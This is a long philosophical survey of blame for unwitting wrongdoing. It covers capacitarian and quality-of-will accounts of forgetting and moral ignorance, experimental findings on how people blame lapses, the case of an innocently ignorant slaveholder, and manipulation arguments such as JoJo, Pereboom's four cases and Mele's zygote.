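Clarke separates blame for the act from blame for the ignorance behind it. Ann is to blame for driving through the sign, but perhaps not for failing to realise that her attention had dropped. That failure was faulty, meaning that it fell below a standard she could have met, and so it does not excuse her. This differs from the attributionist idea that her driving expresses something bad about her. Fernando Rudy-Hiller doubts that ignorance can be faulty without being blameworthy. He holds people directly blameworthy for their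 ignorance if they had the capacity to gain the awareness they lacked and no significant obstacle kept them from using it. Since he regards this unobstructed capacity as a form of control over one's awareness, he can keep the principle that responsibility requires control.

In *Vigilance and Control* (2020), Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas look for a more specific ability. They note that theories of responsibility usually trace conduct to some positive feature of the agent, and that unwitting omissions involve no obvious feature of this kind. They treat many such omissions as failures of vigilance, the capacity that keeps people alert to considerations that bear on what they ought to do. Someone with a pan on the stove can read a newspaper and still stay ready to check the pan, so being vigilant does not require thinking about everything at once. A person can also be more or less vigilant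 as the situation demands. On this account, Carol's fault lay in how she managed her attention, and the same lapse could happen to someone who cared a great deal about her roommates.

Clarke also replies to Talbert that Ann, though she showed no ill will, failed to show the goodwill she would have shown by keeping her mind on the road. Clarke grants that resentment may not be fitting but thinks that anger still is. This concession seems right, and it narrows the dispute, because Talbert could agree that the victim's family will be angry and deny only that Ann has wronged them in a way that calls for resentment. A capacitarian who wants to blame people like Ann in the full sense still has to explain why a failure of attention merits such blame.

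### Whether capacity gives control

Nelkin argued against Sher that Alessandra did not control her failure to remember. Nelkin and Rickless press the same objection against other capacitarians, because an unused capacity to remember does not give a person control over whether she remembers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even the capacities people use intentionally only make awareness more likely. For example, Bob can ask himself whether the boy can manage the dog, but he cannot make himself remember what he needs to.

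Clarke thinks such a failure is a fault but not a breach of an obligation, and compares it with envy, which can be a moral fault even though nobody can stop envying at will. But envy is a bad attitude, and Carol's forgetting wasn't. The comparison therefore helps more to show that there is a fault than to explain why the fault would leave her without an excuse.

Rudy-Hiller replies with a wider account of control, on which an unimpaired capacity and a normal opportunity to use it are enough. Nelkin and Rickless would presumably say that they doubt exactly this. Appealing to vigilance is a better answer, because people can partly control how alert they are, for example when they try to stay awake in a lecture. But Ann would have paid closer attention only if it had occurred to her that she needed to, and it did not. Clarke says that she could have realised this too. That may be true, but it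 relies on another capacity she did not use, and the same objection applies to that one.

Michael Zimmerman thinks that responsibility for an omission requires awareness that one could have acted otherwise. He imagines Sam, who walks past a department store without knowing that its millionth customer will win a prize and that he would have been the one. Nobody would blame Sam for not winning. Clarke thinks this is because Sam had no evidence of the prize. He changes the case so that Sam and his wife have read about the prize in the morning paper, and Sam sees the sign in the window saying that the next customer will win it. If Sam simply fails to make the connection, Clarke is right that a complaint from his wife would make sense, though it may be closer to exasperation than to moral blame.

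William Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, accepts that capacities matter but denies that they are enough. He thinks they matter because they give people a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, and a person has such an opportunity only if she is aware of some risk. She must believe at the time, at least implicitly, that what she is doing is risky in a general way, and she must be disposed to believe in the specific risk. Ann may well meet this condition, since experienced drivers have some sense that letting their minds wander is dangerous. The grandmother at the card table probably doesn't. This is a sensible place to draw a line, but drawing it there means giving up the capacitarian's claim to explain blame for lapses in which nothing seemed risky.

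### How people judge forgetting

Experiments can test the error theory and philosophers' claims about common sense, though they can't show whether forgetful people deserve blame. Murray and colleagues ran three online experiments using stories in which a man called Randy forgets to do something he has agreed or planned to do. He cares about the task in half of the stories and, independently of this, is either under heavy stress or only mildly distracted when he forgets. Each participant read one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far Randy was at fault, how much others should blame him and how guilty he should feel.

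The effect sizes below are partial eta-squared values, which give the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other.

| Experiment | Participants | What Randy forgets | Effect of stress on blame | Effect of care on blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | To buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 399 | The same, in a revised story | 0.152 | 0.034 |
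| 3 | 387 | To send in a travel form at work | 0.360 | 0.003 (not significant) |

People blamed Randy less when he was under stress, but they still held him somewhat responsible. Caring about the task made much less difference. Murray and colleagues had predicted that it would make no difference, and they admit that the data do not confirm this, since even in the third experiment care slightly lowered ratings of guilt and moral responsibility. Their abstract is therefore too strong in saying that care doesn't affect these judgments. Murray and colleagues take the results to support capacitarians, because stress makes it harder for people to use their capacities.

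An attributionist can explain much of the same pattern. In the third experiment, the stressful event is news that Randy's father is in hospital, and the mild distraction is a spare football ticket. Forgetting a form because his father is ill shows nothing bad about Randy's priorities, while forgetting it because of a football ticket may show something slightly bad about them. Murray and colleagues reply that if stress mattered only as a sign of what Randy cares about, his care for the task should also have had a larger effect. But they varied how much he cared about cake ingredients or a conference. They didn't vary how much he cared about his wife and his friend, which is what Smith would want to know.

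The experiments count against part of the error theory, because people blamed someone who forgot even when the outcome was not terrible. In the cake stories, the worst result is a party without a cake, and average blame ratings in the first experiment were still above the midpoint of the scale. But every version of a story had the same outcome, so Murray and colleagues could not test whether a worse outcome makes people think the person cared less.

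Other psychologists have studied the effect of outcomes, though not in cases of forgetting. In an experiment with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues (2023) varied whether an agent was armed and whether a suspected intruder came to harm. People judged the agent more negligent when the outcome was worse, and this largely explained why they also blamed him more. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) likewise report in their review, *Mental states*, that people infer more carelessness from severe harms, and that they impose stiffer penalties for such harms even after allowing for perceived negligence. So Levy and Talbert are right that a bad outcome can distort people's view of the person who caused it. But the distortion may concern how careful she was rather than how much she cared, and a capacitarian can accept that people exaggerate a real fault.

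Later experiments on mental lapses have focused on control. In *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, Murray, Krasich and colleagues (2022) propose that people blame a negligent person according to how much control that person seems to have had over their own mind. But in their first study, perceived control on its own accounted for only about 9% of the variation in blame (Murray, *Supplementary data for "Mental control and attributions of blame"*), so the proposal leaves a good deal unexplained.

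Irving, Murray and colleagues, in *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, study the difference between evidence and expression experimentally. In their example, Randy burns a friend's birthday cake because his mind is elsewhere. The 240 participants blamed him more when they read that he could easily have brought his thoughts back to the cake than when they read that he could not. Whether he was generally forgetful or conscientious made no significant difference. A further experiment with 225 people, who weren't told how much control Randy had that day, suggested why. People thought a forgetful Randy had less control, which lowered blame by about 0.45 points on the seven-point scale. But his forgetfulness also raised blame directly by about 0.63 points, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

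Irving and colleagues infer that people use character both as evidence of a person's state of mind and as something to blame in its own right. In their last experiment, people who learned that Randy was forgetful thought that burning the cake reflected more of the kind of person he is "deep down inside", and blamed him more for that reason. This seems to support Sher, who holds that a harmless trait can make a lapse the agent's own, and it poses a problem for anyone who thinks only bad attitudes count. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers measured people's beliefs about Randy's control and character and inferred from statistical patterns how these beliefs affected blame.

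In the largest recent project, *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 people. They found that people usually blame someone more for a failure when that person says "I forgot." This seems to be because people think the forgetting could and should have been prevented. But forgetting lowered blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

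These results fit capacitarian accounts, but they also fit others. Someone who thinks a person should have prevented her lapse may mean that she should have remembered, as Clarke holds, or that she should have set a reminder the day before, as defenders of tracing hold. Making an effort to remember is also an ordinary way of showing that one cares, so Smith, too, would expect it to reduce blame.

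## Whether blame is fair to those who could not have known better

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame wrongdoers who care far too little about the people they hurt but had almost no chance of learning that they were doing wrong. These cases differ from lapses, which can happen to someone who cares deeply about the person she lets down.

The usual example, which Rosen discusses in *Culpability and Ignorance*, is an ancient slaveholder. He buys and sells people, forces them to work and breaks up their families. He knows that slaves are human beings like himself, and he thinks being a slave is terrible luck. But slavery is not controversial among the people he knows, and he believes it is permissible. Seeing that it was wrong would have taken extraordinary moral vision, so we can suppose that his ignorance is not his fault, however he came to hold this belief.

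Rosen's view implies that this man is not to blame for owning slaves. Rosen distinguishes whether an act was wrong from whether the agent is to blame for it, so this is not a defence of slavery. Many real slaveholders may have had a worse excuse than he did, because people who live off slave labour have a motive not to examine it closely, but the example requires only one slaveholder whose ignorance was innocent.

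### Contempt without knowledge of wrong

Quality-of-will theorists think that even this slaveholder is to blame. When he beats a slave for working slowly, he shows how little her interests count with him, whatever he thinks about the permissibility of slavery. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, defends this verdict with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

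1. Blame is typically a response to whatever makes an act objectionable from the point of view of the person blaming.
2. An act can be objectionable because it expresses a judgment about how much other people's interests matter, such as the contemptuous judgment that they do not matter at all.
3. An act can express such a judgment even if the wrongdoer does not know that it is wrong, is not at fault for not knowing, and could not reasonably be expected to know.
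4. So a wrongdoer can be to blame for an act although her moral ignorance is blameless.

The slaveholder can show contempt in this sense without feeling it. He may pity his slaves and still treat their pain as no serious objection to what he does. Talbert describes this contempt as a judgment that other people's interests "do not matter, and that their objections can be overlooked." A person can make that judgment without ever asking whether it is moral, so innocent ignorance does seem compatible with contempt.

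Neil Levy and David Shoemaker doubt that it is always fair to blame people who could not have known better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish failing to respect someone from disrespecting her, and think that disrespect requires the ability to understand the norms one is violating. A person who cannot see why anyone else's interests should count may therefore be unable to express the ill will that blame responds to. This is a serious objection to blaming people with severe moral impairments, but it is less convincing for a slaveholder, who presumably respects other free men and would be outraged if a neighbour sold his son.

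Talbert's argument does not imply that every morally ignorant wrongdoer is to blame. A nurse might hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient because everyone who trained her taught that the truth only makes dying harder. Even if this is wrong, and she knows she is withholding the truth, her act expresses concern for the patient, though she is mistaken about what concern requires. If she has an excuse, it comes from her good will. On Talbert's view, moral ignorance matters only because it sometimes accompanies good will, which the morally ignorant slaveholder lacks.

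Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman agree with Talbert that moral ignorance is not in itself an excuse. Harman adds that the ignorance can be blameworthy too, because a mistaken moral belief can show that a person cares too little about what matters morally. On her view, the slaveholder may be to blame for thinking slavery permissible as well as for beating his slaves.

Arpaly judges people by how they respond to the features that make acts right or wrong. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. Like Sher, she gives Huck credit, because she thinks he is responding to Jim's humanity. If someone can deserve credit for doing right while believing he is doing wrong, it would be odd if people who believed they were doing right could never deserve blame.

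Some philosophers deny that Huck deserves praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral praise is for people who do the right thing intentionally, which requires knowing what the right thing is. Zimmerman even thinks Huck is blameworthy, since he does what he believes to be wrong. This is very hard to accept. Experiments by David Faraci and Shoemaker also suggest that most people don't treat moral knowledge as necessary for either praise or blame, though this won't persuade a volitionist who already thinks much ordinary blame is mistaken.

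### Why the facts still matter

Most quality-of-will theorists still excuse factual ignorance, because what an act expresses depends on what the agent takes himself to be doing. If the slaveholder buys cloth made by slaves but believes free weavers made it, his purchase does not show that he thinks the weavers' freedom unimportant. Talbert and Harman hold that to be blameworthy, a person must know about the features that make an act wrong, such as the pain it causes, but need not recognise that they make it wrong. Arpaly does not require this knowledge, since she thinks people can respond to such features without being aware of them.

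Angela Smith thinks that not knowing the facts can express too little concern. If the slaveholder does not know that his overseer is starving the field hands, this may be because their lives do not interest him. In that case, Smith's view seems better than one that strictly requires factual knowledge for blame, because his indifference explains his ignorance.

Levy objected that if plants turned out to feel pain, attributionists would have to blame everyone who had ever trodden on one. Smith replied in 2008 that Levy was confusing responsibility with blameworthiness. On her view, someone who treads on a plant violates no norm that they could be expected to accept, because reasonable people have no reason to think that plants feel pain.

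This reply answers the plant case, but it gives Smith an epistemic condition of her own, which the slaveholder might try to use by saying that the reasonable people of his time all accepted slavery. Smith can answer that he had evidence, since he could see his slaves suffer, whereas nobody has ever seen a plant in pain. This answer works if a reasonable person is someone who gives proper weight to what he sees. But if a reasonable person only has to reason competently from the beliefs of his society, the slaveholder may still have an excuse.

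### Fairness and desert

Rosen objects that it is unfair to blame someone for an act if he blamelessly believes that there is no compelling moral reason against it. Levy explains why with an argument he first made about Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthlessness is merely aggressive. Levy holds that a person is to blame for violating a standard only if it is reasonable to expect him to meet it, and that this is reasonable only if he could meet it by reasoning and not just by luck. But a person can reason only from what he himself takes to be reasons. Nothing the slaveholder takes to be a reason supports freeing his slaves, so if he did free them it would be a kind of accident.

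The last step is too quick, because people do reason their way from old moral beliefs to new ones. The slaveholder believes that slaves are like him and that slavery is a dreadful fate, and he surely thinks that a free man may complain if someone ruins him for profit. He is not far from concluding that slaves may complain too. Levy can reply that nothing prompts him to put these beliefs together. That may be true, but it shows only that he is unlikely to reach the conclusion, not that he is unable to.

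Levy's own standard for blame is also extremely high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded in 2011 that even people who act against their own moral judgment are not blameworthy. If nobody is ever to blame, the slaveholder's innocence has little to do with what he in particular could have known.

FitzPatrick makes a related objection without relying on Levy's standard. He thinks wrongdoers deserve negative reactions and adverse treatment only if, and partly because, it was reasonable to expect them to do better. He judges what is reasonable by their abilities and the opportunities their society gave them, so he can blame some ignorant wrongdoers, such as Potter. But his principle implies that the slaveholder does not deserve blame, however contemptuous he was, if his society gave him no real opportunity to learn better.

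Talbert grants that someone like the slaveholder may have had no rational way to arrive at the right act, but he concludes that blame does not require one. In his view, it is not unfair to blame a person who knowingly and deliberately harmed us, even if we could not reasonably expect him to see that it was wrong. This reply is most persuasive from the slave's point of view. Her owner meant to hurt her and thought that her pain hardly mattered. It would be strange to tell her that she has no right to resent this because his friends all thought the same.

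Scanlon also denies that blame depends on whether the wrongdoer could have avoided acting wrongly. Smith notes that by 2008 Scanlon was emphasising what conduct means for people's relations with one another. If blame consists largely in changing one's attitude to someone because of what he has shown about himself, it might not matter whether he had an opportunity to do better. The slave has reason to withhold trust and good will from her owner, and he has no claim to them even if he did not know he was wronging her. But R. Jay Wallace and Susan Wolf object that Scanlon's account of blame leaves out resentment. If they are right, his reply shows that the slave need not trust her owner, but not that he deserves her resentment.

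Pamela Hieronymi, Smith and Talbert understand blame as a form of moral protest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea is appealing partly because a protest can be legitimate even when the wrongdoer could not have known better. A slave who protests is insisting that she matters, and this is true whatever her owner could have understood.

These replies succeed better for some kinds of blame than for others. It does seem unfair to make the slaveholder suffer as punishment for something he could not have known was wrong, but the slave's private resentment deprives the slaveholder of nothing he was entitled to. Public disgrace is harder to judge, because it can ruin a person's life although it consists mostly of other people's attitudes. FitzPatrick would apply his principle to all of these. Talbert has described a case in which the principle looks doubtful, but he has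 not refuted it. He evidently thinks the matter needs more argument, since *Blaming Reasonable Wrongdoers* (Talbert 2023) still treats unfairness as the most important objection to blaming people who reasonably believe they are doing nothing objectionable.

It may also seem unfair to single out the slaveholder when he was no worse than his neighbours. Arpaly's *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”* takes up a similar question about Noah, whom Genesis describes in those words. Interpreters have long disagreed about whether he was really righteous or only seemed so beside a terrible generation. The comparison does show that the slaveholder was not unusually callous, and perhaps that later critics should not feel superior to him, but it would not comfort his slaves to know that his neighbours would have beaten them too.

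### The charge of shallowness

Rudy-Hiller suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the two sides start from different conceptions of responsibility. Rosen, Levy and FitzPatrick focus on what wrongdoers could reasonably have avoided, while quality-of-will theorists focus on what conduct reveals about a person's moral outlook. Critics of attributionism think the second conception is too thin to support blame.

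In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf criticises theories that hold people responsible for whatever expresses their real selves. She points out that an earthquake or a defective tyre can cause harm and have bad qualities, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Wolf concedes that an act can show that a person has bad qualities too. But blaming someone is a deeper judgement than calling a tyre defective, and she argues that these theories do not explain the difference.

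J. J. C. Smart accepted the shallow conception. He thought that saying someone behaved badly is like saying a footballer is incompetent, and he called this kind of assessment "dispraise". For Smart, it makes sense to blame a lazy boy but not a stupid one for not doing his homework, and the only reason is that blame can change the lazy boy's behaviour. Like Wolf and most other philosophers, Smith thinks this leaves out something important.

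Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) offers attributionists a partial defence. He borrows an example from Peter van Inwagen, whose colleague denied that anyone is morally responsible for anything but called it shoddy when someone stole some of his books. Van Inwagen took this to show that the colleague did believe in moral responsibility. Watson thinks the colleague might have been consistent. Calling the theft shoddy attributes it to the thief and treats him as someone who cares little about how people should behave. This is responsibility as attributability, and Watson thinks it is more than superficial because it concerns what a person values.

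Watson's other face of responsibility is accountability. Holding someone accountable involves making demands on him and thinking that he deserves adverse treatment or negative attitudes if he does not meet them. Because this can harm him, it raises a question of fairness, and Watson thinks he must have had a fair opportunity to avoid such treatment. If the slaveholder had no such opportunity, his cruelty could be attributable to him without his being accountable for it.

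Separating attributability from accountability would let Talbert and Rosen both be right, but attributionists reject this compromise. They hold that if an act is attributable to a person in the right way, others may also hold that person accountable for it. Smith argues that Watson's category of appraisal is unstable. If calling the thief's conduct "shoddy" only means that it falls below a standard, as a badly made chair might, then Wolf is right that the assessment is shallow. But if it condemns him, it is already moral blame, and no further kind of responsibility is needed to justify it.

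Smith allows that how to treat a wrongdoer is a further question. Someone who spreads malicious rumours about a friend is open to serious moral criticism, but nobody has to punish her. Whether others should rebuke her depends partly on how they are related to her, how much the fault matters and whether she is already sorry. Smith thinks Watson mistakes these conditions on blaming people for conditions on their being blameworthy. Smith is surely right about punishment and public rebuke. Resentment is a harder case, because a person can resent someone without doing anything to him, yet being resented is more than being judged. Watson thinks resentment requires a fair opportunity, while Smith thinks it can be a proper response to the judgment itself.

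In 2005 Levy restated the charge by distinguishing bad people from blameworthy people. He pointed out that even attributionists find fault with someone who has a temporary mental illness without holding him at fault. So showing that a person has an objectionable attitude does not show that he is to blame for it, and attributionists need a further argument that he is.

Smith argues that to criticize someone morally is to ask him to justify himself. A vicious dog has a bad disposition, and a toddler may be bratty, but it makes no sense to ask either to justify how it sees its reasons. It does make sense to ask a cruel adult why he thinks other people's pain is no reason to stop. His being bad therefore involves judging badly, and Smith thinks we cannot call his judgments bad while denying that he is responsible for them. Denying his responsibility, she thinks, means treating him as someone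 to manage or train rather than someone to reason with. She concludes that it is more respectful "to be blamed for our moral faults than to be pitied for them."

This is a strong reply to Wolf, since nobody can ask a tyre to justify itself. It also shows why the slaveholder doesn't belong in the same class as a vicious dog. But it doesn't show that excusing him is disrespectful. When we tell Ed, the walker who missed the boundary signs, that he could not have known he was trespassing, we do not treat him as incapable of reasoning. A volitionist can likewise argue with the slaveholder, demand that he free his slaves, and expect him to be ashamed once he understands, while accepting that he had an excuse until then. Smith has shown that he is answerable for his judgment, but Levy can still distinguish the bad from the blameworthy, because judging badly is different from having no excuse for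 it.

### Three senses or one

Shoemaker thinks there are three kinds of moral responsibility. In his view, attributability concerns a person's character, including deep emotional commitments she could not give reasons for. Answerability concerns her evaluative judgments, which she can be expected to defend. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and makes her liable to sanctions, including angry reproach, if she flouts the demands that define her relationship with them. He thinks Smith's theory covers only answerability.

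Shoemaker illustrates answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, Martha drops hints every year about what she wants for their anniversary, and every year George misses them and buys her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She gives up hinting and is quietly disappointed in him. In the other story, she discovers that he has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. He thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.

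Smith replied in 2012 that George is responsible in the same way in both stories, because his gifts and his affairs both reflect what he thinks important. Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are much worse. Smith then changed the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper and asks George why he bothers, when he must see that she doesn't like carnations. On Shoemaker's account, George might now seem accountable as well as answerable, but nothing about him or the flowers has changed. Smith concluded that Martha's reaction cannot determine which kind of responsibility George has.

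This is a good objection to using reactions to tell the two kinds apart. But Shoemaker also appeals to the kind of norm that George has broken, which gives his distinction more support. Falling short of what a marriage could be is different in kind from violating its basic terms. Smith can treat that as a difference between two wrongs, but it is not obvious that she has to, especially if only the graver kind makes a person liable to sanctions.

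Smith admits that the conditions of responsibility can depend on the response. If being responsible meant being a fit target for eternal damnation, she says, the conditions would almost certainly be stricter. But the same reasoning could apply to less extreme responses, and Watson thinks it already applies to resentment. Smith answers that disappointment, resentment and reproach lie on one continuum, and that answerability is enough for all of them. Her position is reasonable, but the continuum does not prove it, because the burden on the wrongdoer may increase along it until fairness begins to matter.

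Smith argues against a separate kind of attributability partly from how people talk. Someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting Bill in hospital after a terrible accident will probably take the word back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith infers that we judge people's characters in this way only when we think they are answerable for the attitudes behind their conduct. That seems true of "coward" and "disloyal", but not of every word for character. Someone who calls a friend scatterbrained need not take it back on learning that his absent-mindedness doesn't reflect any judgment he has made.

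Shoemaker also argues that it is pointless to demand that someone justify an attitude for which she can give no reasons, such as a mother's love for her serial killer son. In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith's unified account by drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that a person can accept the question "Why?" as appropriate and still answer that there is no reason. Hubbs thinks such a person is answerable even though she has no answer. If he is right, a man who knows that his racist attitudes have no support cannot avoid criticism by saying he has no reasons for them.

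### What follows for someone who forgets

Anscombe's question also shows why a lapse is harder for the unified account than a racist attitude. Hubbs explains that an agent can reject the question if she did not know that her act fit the description. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps water into a house without knowing that it is poisoned. He can say why he is pumping, but if asked why he is poisoning the household, he can reply that he didn't know he was. Alessandra can likewise reply that she didn't know she was leaving her dog to suffer in the van. Hubbs's defence therefore covers people who know what they think or do and have no reason for it, but it doesn't obviously cover people who forget.

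Smith can answer that the question for Alessandra is about her priorities, not about an act she did not know she was performing. That is a fair question to ask the friend who forgot a birthday. Whether it applies to Alessandra depends on whether her forgetting reflected a judgment about what mattered, and her devotion to her children does not settle that.

If there are several kinds of responsibility, Alessandra may have some but not others. Her lapse might be attributable to her because it came from her tendency to become absorbed in a dispute, much as Sher thinks, and a neighbour could reasonably decide not to leave a puppy with her. But she may not be answerable for forgetting if no judgment lay behind it. On Watson's view, she is accountable only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid the lapse. Clarke and other capacitarians would say that her ability to remember gave her that opportunity,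 whereas Levy would say that the ability was no use to her while she was not thinking of the dog. On Shoemaker's view, accountability depends on her regard for others, so if that was not deficient, there is little to hold her accountable for.

The same theories can therefore judge Alessandra and the slaveholder quite differently:

| View | The slaveholder, if his ignorance was innocent | Alessandra, if she made no earlier mistake |
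|---|---|---|
| Volitionists such as Rosen | Has an excuse | Has an excuse |
| Quality-of-will theorists such as Talbert and Harman | Is to blame, because his acts express contempt | Has an excuse, because she did not know the facts and showed no contempt |
| Smith | Is to blame | Is to blame only if her forgetting reflects too little concern |
| Capacitarians such as Clarke | Has an excuse if his situation made it unreasonable to expect him to know better | Is to blame if she should and could have remembered |

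Quality-of-will theorists and capacitarians can thus reach opposite verdicts on both Alessandra and the slaveholder, although neither group accepts volitionism. Talbert can say that Alessandra's children are wrong to resent her for an indifference she did not have, but not that they are wrong to care about what she did. A capacitarian can defend their anger, but must then explain why she deserves it when a man who beat his slaves may not. The capacitarian answer is that she was able to remember, whereas the slaveholder was not able to see that he was acting wrongly. That may be correct about who had the better opportunity, but it is much less plausible as an account of whom it makes sense to resent.

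## Upbringing, manipulation and design

The slaveholder learned his way of thinking from people he did not choose. Similarly, Alessandra's genes, parents and teachers helped give her the powers of concentration that kept her mind on the dispute while her dog lay in the van. If a lapse is a person's own because it came from her psychology, it seems to matter how she acquired that psychology, especially if someone else gave it to her on purpose.

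### Origins or present structure

In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) uses "historicism" for the view that someone who is not responsible for having certain values and desires is not fully responsible for acting on them. If historicism is true, two people with identical psychologies could do the same thing for the same reasons, and only one of them might be to blame.

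Harry Frankfurt holds the opposite, structural view, on which only the present arrangement of a person's mind matters to responsibility. He compares two drug addicts who cannot resist their craving. One is glad to have it, and the other hates it. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict can be responsible for taking the drug because he endorses the desire that moves him, however he came to endorse it. He says the same of people whose minds others have thoroughly rearranged.

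John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that brainwashing could produce a person's endorsement of a craving as easily as the craving itself. They hold that an agent is responsible for an act only if she has made the psychological mechanism behind it her own by taking responsibility for that mechanism. Roughly, this means she has come to see herself, as children do while growing up, as someone others can fairly praise or blame for what she does.

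Alfred Mele uses a well-known example to argue that a person's history matters. A dean wants Beth, a philosopher, to be as productive as her colleague Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth all of Ann's values. Beth examines her new devotion to work and wholeheartedly approves. Mele calls the result "ersatz self-government", because Ann developed her values herself, while Beth's were imposed on her and she cannot shed them. This inability matters because Mele does not require people to have formed their own values if they can get rid of them.

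Most attributionists, including Arpaly, Harman and Talbert, agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not depend on a person's history. Unlike him, they do not require that the person endorse the motive he acts on. Talbert describes someone who neglects an obligation for a trivial pastime while disapproving of its hold on him. Talbert holds that he is still to blame, because he saw the pastime as a reason and gave it more weight than the person he let down. On this view, other people can learn how much weight he gives their interests without knowing his past.

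### The dictator's son

Discussions of upbringing usually start with Susan Wolf's 1987 example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, comes to admire him, and as an adult sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. He meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

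Wolf thinks a responsible person must be sane, by which she means able to tell right from wrong. Everyone grows up with values they could not help acquiring, and JoJo's upbringing excuses him only because it left him unable to see what is wrong with his values. This explanation differs from historicism, although it sounds similar, and a brain disease with the same effect would presumably excuse him too. She extends the point to slaveholders and Nazis, who she thinks were not fully responsible if their societies had left them unable to correct their values.

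Wolf relies on readers agreeing that JoJo is not responsible, but many do not. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave each of three versions of the story to a different group of 30 students and asked them to rate how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story did not mention his childhood. It was 4.77 when he grew up as Wolf describes, in a country cut off from the outside world, and nobody in that group thought him entirely free of blame. In the third version, JoJo also spends a year abroad, where he sees leaders treat their subjects with respect. The average was 4.93, not significantly different from 4.77.

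Wolf could take the last result as support. If a year abroad makes no difference to how people judge JoJo, perhaps they think he is incapable of learning. Faraci and Shoemaker instead suggest that people think he could have learned, but blame him less because it would have been hard. They also point out that not knowing something does not prove that one could not have known it. Groups of 30 are too small to settle this, and the students rated only JoJo's blameworthiness, not what he was capable of. These students did treat a terrible upbringing as a reason to blame someone less, but not as a full excuse.

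JoJo tortures people knowingly, but his story can be adapted to lapses. Suppose he locks up a servant, meaning to release him that afternoon, but forgets about him for a week. Angela Smith could say that the forgetting reflects how little the servant matters to JoJo, and that JoJo's childhood explains this attitude without making it any less his. Wolf would have to excuse the forgetting if she excuses the torture, since both come from values he could not correct. But Wolf's condition does not excuse Alessandra, who can tell right from wrong. It would not excuse her even if her parents had trained her from infancy to shut out distractions, because that training would not have damaged her understanding of what she owes to animals.

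### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

Other philosophers use manipulation to argue against compatibilism as a whole. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable. Matheson (2016) explains that a manipulation argument begins with a case that is supposed to be a counterexample to the conditions compatibilists set on responsibility.

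Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each of them, Professor Plum kills White after reasoning in a way that meets the usual compatibilist conditions:

- In Case 1, neuroscientists created Plum and directly manipulate his reasoning with radio-like technology.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him in advance to reason in this way.
- In Case 3, the influence of his society and culture determined his character, and so his reasoning.
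- In Case 4, he is a normal human being in a deterministic universe.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility changes from each case to the next.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. If he is not responsible in Case 4, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Pereboom justifies moving from one case to the next by arguing that Plum is not responsible in the early cases because forces beyond his control determine what he does. Such forces also determine what he does in Case 4.

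Mele's zygote argument needs only one strange case. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which zygote (fertilised egg) would grow into a person who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman named Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up normally, and thirty years later he thinks carefully and does just what Diana planned. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

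1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

The first premise is less plausible than Pereboom's and the second is more plausible, because nobody interferes with Ernie during his life. Only Diana's foresight and plan distinguish him from a neighbour whose identical zygote formed in the usual way.

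If either argument succeeds, it excuses knowing and unwitting wrongdoers alike. A woman who deliberately leaves her dog to suffer would have the same excuse as Alessandra, so neither argument supports volitionists against Sher or Smith. Compatibilists have to answer both arguments whichever side they take on unwitting wrongdoing.

### Accepting the verdict or finding a difference

One reply, often called the hard line, is to deny that manipulation removes responsibility. Michael McKenna gives this reply to Pereboom, and Talbert gives it to Mele's example of Beth.

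Talbert would excuse some manipulated people. He would not blame the brainwashed soldiers in the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, who carry out instructions that bypass their own desires and values. He would also excuse someone overwhelmed by a single implanted impulse. He compares this with a case in which Warren Quinn imagines being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, although he sees nothing good about its being on. An irresistible urge of this kind reveals nothing about what a person takes to be a reason. Beth is different because her new values guide her judgments as anyone's values do.

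Talbert then supposes that Beth, in her new zeal for success, deliberately injures Ann to slow a rival's research. He argues that if Ann may not blame Beth, Ann has to treat the injury as though a wild animal had mauled her, when a cool and reflective person held her in contempt. Historicists need not accept this comparison. They can agree that Beth's contempt is real and that Ann may protect herself from it, but deny that Beth deserves resentment for an attitude the dean arranged for her to have.

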